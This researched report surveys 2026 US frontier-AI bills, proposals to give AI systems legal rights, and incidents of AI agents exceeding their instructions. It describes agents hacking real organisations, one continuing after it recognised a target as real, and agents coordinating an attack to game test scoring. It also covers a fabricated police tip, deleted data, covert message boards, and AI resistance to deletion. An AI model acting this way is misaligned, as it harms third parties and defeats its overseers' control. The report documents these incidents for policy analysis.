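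The ban follows most directly from Bengio and colleagues' argument. If losing control of a superintelligent agent would be irreversible, a power to halt it afterwards is useless, and even halting it at the last moment depends on officials recognising the danger in time. But a national ban would cover only one country's developers. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

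### Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect

A power to stop dangerous models is useful only if somebody can identify them. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it would put heavier duties on richer developers. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it.

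The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The organisation would see the company's unredacted records, judge whether its safety plan is good enough, and report at least every six months. It would also cover models used only inside the company. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

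Both kinds of inspector have a reason to be lenient, because the developer hires them and can choose someone else next time. The bill forbids developers to tie an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and Anthropic's draft has the same rule for its evaluators. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favorable result, but an inspector may still be lenient to win another contract.

The threat of losing a licence partly counters this conflict of interest. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence if models that an organisation had approved turned out to be unsafe, and could demand more assessments at any time. But victims of a disaster could sue a licensed organisation only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Congress could deal with the conflict more directly by having the department assign the inspectors and pay them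 from a fee on developers.

These organisations would also apply a strange standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations, and Jones's results varied enormously with his assumptions. An inspector who expected AI to cure most diseases could approve a very dangerous model without misapplying the standard.

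The government office supervising all this might be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the office would have, including licensing the verification organisations, reviewing every company's incident reports and advising on emergency orders. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations. The bill would charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. An office without enough money or expertise would depend on the companies for information and advice, which is how regulatory capture often begins.

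The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them could avoid burdening small companies, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations could eventually be as dangerous as today's best ones, and Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

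Capture could also happen at a higher level, because a political appointee would decide whether to stop a model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions. Whatever they find, an official with sole power over a company's main product will attract intense lobbying from that company and its rivals.

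### Whether states may go further

Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has caused some of the fiercest opposition. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) names the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, among those who objected. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan split off from that draft, overrides fewer state laws but has no expiry date.

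The case for pre-emption is that a developer sells the same model everywhere and shouldn't have to file different reports in fifty states. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, and their protections for children. For example, California could still regulate the café chain's purchasing agent, but it could not demand a safety plan from the company that trained the agent's model.

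Uniform rules are less useful if they are weak or take effect late. States would have to stop enforcing the duties that the FRONTIER Act displaces as soon as it became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety plans. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal duties begin. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law, so its own draft fits that position only if the draft counts as strong.

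Lau and colleagues, citing a report in Politico, say that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could still demand more from developers. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

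### The bills after the midterm elections

No federal law on frontier models had passed by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they take control in January. Trump can still veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

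Trump may not oppose every bill, since his administration has already forced models offline and the FRONTIER Act would give it a firmer legal basis for doing so. He might be more likely to object to the clause that stops him from using other powers for the same purpose, or to a rewrite that leaves stricter state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November but hadn't reached a vote in the full House. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

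Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, co-chairs a new House group on AI safety, which may help the bill win votes from both parties. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its draft law. A member of Congress would have to introduce the draft before it could become law.

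Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in both houses in September. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored it, reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are more modest and seem more likely to pass, since both have Republican sponsors.

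State legislatures may act before Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to regulate data centres and digital surveillance. If those states also pass frontier-model laws, pre-emption will be harder to settle in Washington, because more governors and attorneys general will have their own laws to defend.

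## The case for giving AI systems legal rights and duties

The measures described so far treat an AI system as a company's property that someone restricts, inspects or switches off. A few writers think highly capable AI would be safer if it were a legal party that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law To Values". He compared future robots to immigrants, arguing that a country should care mostly that newcomers are productive and obey the law, and much less whether they share the natives' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, humans would be like retirees abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live well on their savings as long as the local law protected their property. Hanson thought the law would protect it, provided the robots used the same law to keep the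 peace among themselves.

He said less about why a powerful AI would accept the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that legal rights could give it a reason to do so.

### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals partly conflict with people's and which plans around what people are likely to do. It might win a fight with humanity but can't be sure it would. They accept that banning such AI until developers can make it safe might be wise, but ask what the law could do if somebody builds it anyway.

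Under current law, the developer owns the AI and may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has good reason to do so if the AI uses expensive computing power for its own goals. An AI pursuing those goals has good reason to prevent its deletion or retraining. The developer gets the benefit of shutting the AI down, but other people bear much of the risk, because the AI might retaliate against anyone who could take the developer's side.

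In the model, each side either tries to permanently disable the other (an attack) or leaves it alone. The numbers are made up, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| | Humans attack | Humans stay peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI stays peaceful** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

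### Why a right not to be deleted isn't enough

Suppose the law punished developers for deleting an AI but still let them require it to work almost entirely for their benefit. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys then gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

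But this peace is fragile. It holds only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to meet both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because they give something up for it and get nothing directly in return. An AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

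### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts with each other. A contract in which they promised not to attack each other would be worthless, since the side that broke it might destroy the courts. Under an ordinary contract, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it or its property. Corporations already have similar rights.

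In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. The trades are small enough for courts to enforce, and attacking would end them forever.

Attacking is still rational for a side that expects the other to attack. Trade adds a second stable outcome, in which both sides keep trading, so much depends on trust. If continued trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 17%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems legal rights would increase trust even if the rights had no other effect, because it would show that humans intend to trade.

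They leave out discounting, the lower value that people put on later gains, and say that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/*r* in total, which exceeds 5,000 when *r* is below 0.06%. This allows a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only 3% with one trade a week. The argument is therefore strongest if humans and AI trade constantly and neither expects the arrangement to end soon. The model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, although thousands of trades would make the other side richer and so increase that gain.

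There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. And in all these cases, each side had goods or skills that the other wanted, which may not always be true of humans and AI.

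### When the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use its computer chips for something more valuable.

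This argument works if a shortage of chips limits the AI, since people don't need chips to live. If a shortage of energy limits it instead, the AI competes with people for energy they need to survive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. An AI would pay no more for server repairs than it would lose by doing them itself. Suppose directing a repair robot takes ten hours of chip time worth $100 an hour. The AI would then pay a person up to $1,000. If the AI becomes ten times better at everything, an hour of chip time is worth $1,000, but the repair takes only one hour, so the limit is still $1,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, but that happens only if the AI improves faster at its main work than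 at the jobs it pays people to do.

The destruction war would cause may preserve peace for longer. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the resources from war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. But if war destroyed only 2% and the AI had a 95% chance of winning, the AI could expect 93% and would accept peace only if it got at least that much. Humans might survive with very little, and they could also lose their economic power without any attack.

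Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that could win so easily would have to be extraordinarily powerful, and that withholding rights wouldn't save anyone from it. That is true if the AI is already that powerful when the question of rights comes up. The harder case is an AI that becomes that powerful by trading, since it could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, but a court would have to enforce that condition before the AI became too powerful to restrain.

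Hanson's comparison with retirees offers another answer, which could apply even if human labour were worth nothing. It assumes that AI systems will depend on a legal system that they can't easily rewrite to exclude humans. There is historical reason to doubt this assumption, because colonial governments often protected settlers' property from other settlers while letting settlers take land from the people who already lived there.

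### Copies and penalties

The model treats all AI as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because copies with the same goals could coordinate and the first AI of this kind might not have rivals. If so, a million contracts with a million copies would provide less safety than they appear to, since all the copies could stop trading and attack at the same time. They would therefore not give AI a right to copy itself.

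Copies also make punishment harder. Suppose the café's purchasing agent had its own money, defrauded a supplier, and passed the proceeds to a copy of itself before a court could fine it. The fine would collect nothing, and deleting the guilty agent would achieve little if the copy kept pursuing the same goal. Courts would have to treat the agent and its copy as a single defendant, much as they sometimes disregard the legal separation between related companies.

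Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make penalties possible, because an AI with money and a chance to pursue its goals has something to lose. Penalties work only on an AI that has lasting goals and responds predictably to incentives. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) reviewed the evidence on earlier language models and found it mixed. For example, irrelevant details in a prompt could change what a model did. Ward also points out that an AI able to reflect on its goals might change them, and might then stop wanting what a bargain had promised it.

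AI systems without lasting goals have less reason to plan an attack, so Salib and Goldstein's theory isn't really about them. But these systems can still commit fraud or damage computers, and a fine wouldn't deter them, so the law still has to act on their developers and operators.

### A social contract with AI

In *Against Coercion*, a philosophy paper from November, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes stronger rights for AI. She argues that people can't permanently control AI that is faster and more intelligent than they are, so forcing it to obey only teaches it to hide what it wants. Under her alternative, a "Synthetic Social Contract", deleting a qualifying AI would be a crime, and the AI would own its trained parameters and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for its actions.

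Sekatskaya gives several reasons why an AI would keep this bargain. It might come to share human values, and a war could damage the power grids and chip factories it depends on. She also expects that many different AI systems will exist, and that if one tried to take over, the others would help humans stop it because they would fear what it might do if it won.

Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, think there may be only one AI player that matters. Several companies now build frontier models, which supports Sekatskaya's assumption, but their systems could cooperate against humans. Sekatskaya doesn't say how to count copies, which is a serious gap because if every copy had a right to the computing power it needs, an AI could claim more just by copying itself.

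The two proposals also differ on self-improvement and privacy. Sekatskaya wants an AI to be free to modify itself, and would judge it by its behaviour rather than demand access to its internal workings. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to self-improvement, because humans who expected an AI to overtake them would be less likely to respect its other rights. They also oppose broad privacy rights, because humans and AIs are each more likely to start a war if they can't estimate the other's strength. Salib and Goldstein's position is safer, because people need to know whether the AI still has reasons to keep the peace.

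Sekatskaya's contract would also conflict with the emergency powers in the American bills. Besides deletion, she objects to developers interrupting an AI without its consent, which an emergency shutdown would do. A ban on deletion alone wouldn't conflict with those powers, because the government could stop a model and keep its parameters.

### Companies run by software

No American state treats an AI system as a legal person, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that company law may already allow something similar. In his scheme, a person sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program's decisions. The founder then leaves, and the company continues without any human members. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court at the program's direction.

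Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Two such companies could avoid this by owning each other. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes, so a court might refuse to recognise a company set up this way.

Even if it worked, the scheme would provide only part of what Salib and Goldstein want. The company could own money but not a developer's proprietary model, so the developer could still withdraw or retrain the model. A company that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would be harder to stop, though it would still need a bank account and somewhere to run the model.

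An independent AI agent would also need an income. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers agents that could pay for their own operation. An agent that spent $40 a day on computing power and earned $50 could keep renting servers as long as it had customers. Earning that money reliably may be the hard part, because agents still often fail at longer tasks, and an independent one would have no employer to correct its mistakes or cover its losses.

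Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment.

Read literally, Utah's law wouldn't prevent Bayern's scheme, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only direct it. But the law directly obstructs Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since American contract, property and tort law is mostly state law. An AI could sue in Utah in its own name only if the state repealed or amended its ban, or Congress overrode it.

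## Do AI agents stay within their instructions?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI agents sometimes overstep their instructions. If they reliably stayed within them, the case for constraints would rest mainly on misuse, markets and the gradual loss of human influence. The evidence comes from experiments, accidents at companies testing their own models, and ordinary use, in which people have lost data to agents. The experiments measure how often agents overstep, but in artificial conditions. The companies' accidents had real victims, though most happened while safeguards were off. Ordinary use matters most to a business like the café chain, but it has the poorest records.

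### An experiment on a simulated internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied GPT-6 Astra before its public release (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The agent received a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. There was no real connection, and other AI models generated the response to everything the agent tried, so it couldn't harm anyone. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

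*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The system card gives a lower rate for Astra in AISI's testing, 12% (60 of 499 runs), so the rate probably depends on details of the set-up.

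Clearer instructions made a large difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the system card's figure fell from 60 runs to 2 of 500. Even before this change, in a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its written reasoning what the exercise allowed. It often asked for permission to go further and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A business that relies on approval steps should therefore make sure that an agent can't mistake an automated message for approval.

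Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so its higher rate of completed attacks doesn't prove that it is more inclined to attack. Astra also often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the experiment is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. However, AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

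### The same behaviour on the real internet

AISI based the simulation on recent attacks against real software projects, and it had seen one such attack in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

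In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One bad run can cause others, so 9 out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own.

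AISI's mistakes contributed to the agents' overstepping. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and none told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing filters. But bad prompts don't fully explain the result, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

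### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. One of the tests they were working on, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

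In addition to the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) also reports that other agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and testing. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't intend. The report also says that persistence is valuable in an agent but can make misalignment worse. The café owner would want her agent to keep trying when one supplier's website is down, but the same persistence is dangerous when a task has no permitted solution.

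OpenAI said the models were running without the safeguards it uses for its public products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it could have responded to some early signals sooner. The missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the attack, but OpenAI chose to run 1,200 capable agents without them.

### Accidents at a shared contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player has to break into a computer and retrieve hidden data. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test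 environment.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company. In its reasoning, it had judged that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it was using must be fake. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

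Anthropic considers these breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and sees tentative signs that its newer models respond better. The first claim fits Mythos 5's mistake about the simulation reasonably well, but not Opus 4.7's behavior, because that model carried on after its own reasoning had identified the company as real. In two of the four runs, it justified continuing by supposing that the real company must be part of the exercise.

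The search also missed the fourth break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had used AI agents to look through the records and found this case only in August, while preparing material for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made its task impossible, and then broke into an outside system. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it read a user's personal information there after its attempts to abort failed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* says Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5's recklessness.

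An OpenAI model had an accident much like Opus 4.7's. It broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, again in a test environment that Irregular had mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other companies' models. Several of the year's breaches therefore share a cause in one contractor's environment, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that each developer's models misbehave.

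### False tips and visa applications

Agents have also overstepped on government websites. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI apologised. The Kommersant article *Агентам тестируют границы* reports that OpenAI's models also got into internal resources at the US Commerce Department and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

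On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another set of cases. In one, during an automated test on 18 July, an Anthropic model visited a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Geo News (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The model sent the police a tip in which it claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

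NDTV Profit identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. Other agents obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

That describes the damage fairly, but the false tip is more relevant to ordinary business than the hacking cases. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything. It had a browser, a form to fill in and instructions with a gap, much like the café's purchasing agent. Most people would understand that a ban on destructive submissions covers a made-up witness statement in a murder case. The law has a gap too, since Pennsylvania's offence of knowingly giving false reports to the police applies to "a person".

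### Accidents in ordinary use

The best-known early case outside a test happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a customer's database during a freeze on changes, including records on hundreds of executives and companies. TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025) reports that the agent had also been producing fake data, and that Replit's chief executive said the company had added safeguards. Mynavi News' *GoogleのAIエージェントがドライブ全体を削除、AIが非を認め謝罪* (2025) reports that when a developer asked Google's coding agent to clear a cache of temporary files that November, it deleted everything on the drive.

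In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI safety, let an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw manage her email and told it to check with her before acting. According to TechBriefly (2026), the software summarised the conversation when it grew too long, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails while she typed orders to stop. The missing instruction can explain why the agent didn't check with her, but not why it ignored her new orders. Blocking the agent from deleting email would have prevented the deletions despite both failures.

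It can be hard to tell whether an agent or a person is to blame for an incident. In March an agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer who was using it. The advice was wrong, and another employee who followed it made a change that for almost two hours gave engineers access to sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. Meta replied that the agent had merely answered a question and that the employee should have checked the answer, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta's account can be true even though the agent posted without permission.

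Futurism also attributes at least two Amazon Web Services outages in 2025 to Amazon's AI coding tool, which made faulty changes, including deleting an entire coding environment. In March 2026, Amazon's managers acknowledged that AI-assisted changes were disrupting its shopping business and promised more oversight. These outages are weaker evidence of disobedience than the Replit case, because an agent that badly changes a system it has permission to change is incompetent. An engineer with the same access might have made the same mistake.

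METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, to try to exclude such mistakes. By June 2026 it listed 44 cases. Of these, 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the records of what they had done, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

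### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, an AI security company, counted 59 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

| Incident | First action | Discovery | Public disclosure | Total delay |
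|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| AISI's live-internet runs | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | About 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | At least three months |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | September | About eight months |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October | 83 days |

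Companies took much longer to notice most of these incidents than to report them. The organisations Anthropic reached about its first three breaches hadn't noticed anything either. Legal deadlines only speed up reporting. The EU AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe (Fortune, 2026). Even under such a rule, Philadelphia's police, who called the delay unacceptable, would have heard nothing before late September, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip. Finding incidents sooner requires someone watching the agents while they work.

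OpenAI also did not disclose an incident it knew about. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had used a dormant German software wiki as a message board, leaving roughly 17,000 posts (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to CTech, OpenAI officials had learned of the posts weeks earlier. Reuters then found ten more websites that the agents had used, including a teacher's chemistry page.

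OpenAI responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and on 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months. The framework may be speeding up disclosure. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so before the framework the public might not have heard about them.

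### Faulty tests or faulty agents

Sergei Zubarev, founder of Sistemma, told Kommersant that the high-profile cases are almost always staged experiments, and that incidents seem more frequent because companies now publish more about them. Much of the evidence supports him. The worst attacks happened in hacking tests with the usual filters off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its breaches, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The known damage is modest, and clear instructions prevented nearly all the attacks in AISI's simulation.

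The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws the opposite conclusion. He told a conference in November that people are already losing control of AI systems and that this could easily happen in financial markets next. Supporters of this view can point to incidents at developers that didn't share a contractor. In December 2025, for example, researchers working on an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba reported that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. AISI concedes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

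Faulty tests explain how agents could reach real targets, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, or why a model with no hacking task made up a witness statement. The cases at Replit, Google and Meta happened outside tests.

Relying on everyone to configure agents correctly would also be unwise. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a more recent test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor without internet access, but a setup error still gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. A café chain will make such errors more often than a specialist government institute does. The more cautious reading is therefore right about how agents behave, though Zubarev's is more accurate about how much harm they have done so far.

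### Incidents per million tasks

Neither reading shows how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because that depends on how many tasks they performed. If a hundred incidents occurred in 100 million tasks, a business that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day could expect one about every three years, but if they occurred in 100,000 tasks, it could expect one every day.

Most published figures count incidents without counting tasks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, 8% above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If use of agents grew by more than 8% over the same months, agents became safer per task, unless more incidents also went unreported. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,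 and that number has the same limitation.

OpenAI's system card for Astra comes closest to giving a rate at which agents overstep their instructions. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools, and used another AI model to flag misbehaviour. It counted misbehaviour as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. Astra had 34 serious flags, or about 630 per million tasks, and Sol had 73, or about 1,350 per million. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

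The estimate for Astra rests on only 34 flags, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 430 to 880 per million. If 630 is right, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would get a serious flag about every day and a half. A flag doesn't necessarily mean harm, but coding agents inside OpenAI probably have access to far more sensitive systems than an agent that buys paper cups. The simulation may also make the models look better than they are, because Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with under 1% in the original work.

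Two other rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about 43 per million. That rate is too low, because the search missed some cases and many of the runs may have had no live connection. AISI's 10 out of 122 come to about 82,000 per million, for agents that had difficult hacking tasks, an open connection and no filters. These conditions seem to matter more than which company built the model.

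A reliable incident rate for ordinary use would show whether businesses should expect accidents like those in the tests, and whether each new model is safer than the last. It would be less informative about disasters. The attack on Hugging Face did the same damage whether it is counted as one incident or as 700. Agents that can influence one another don't fail independently, so a very large failure can occasionally happen even when the average rate is low.

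OpenAI is well placed to publish such a rate, because it now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools. It has also given METR and three other outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and METR will assess the monitoring. But OpenAI has not yet published one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that in a post on 3 December OpenAI described using AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models, a method that doesn't show how often the problems occur in real use.

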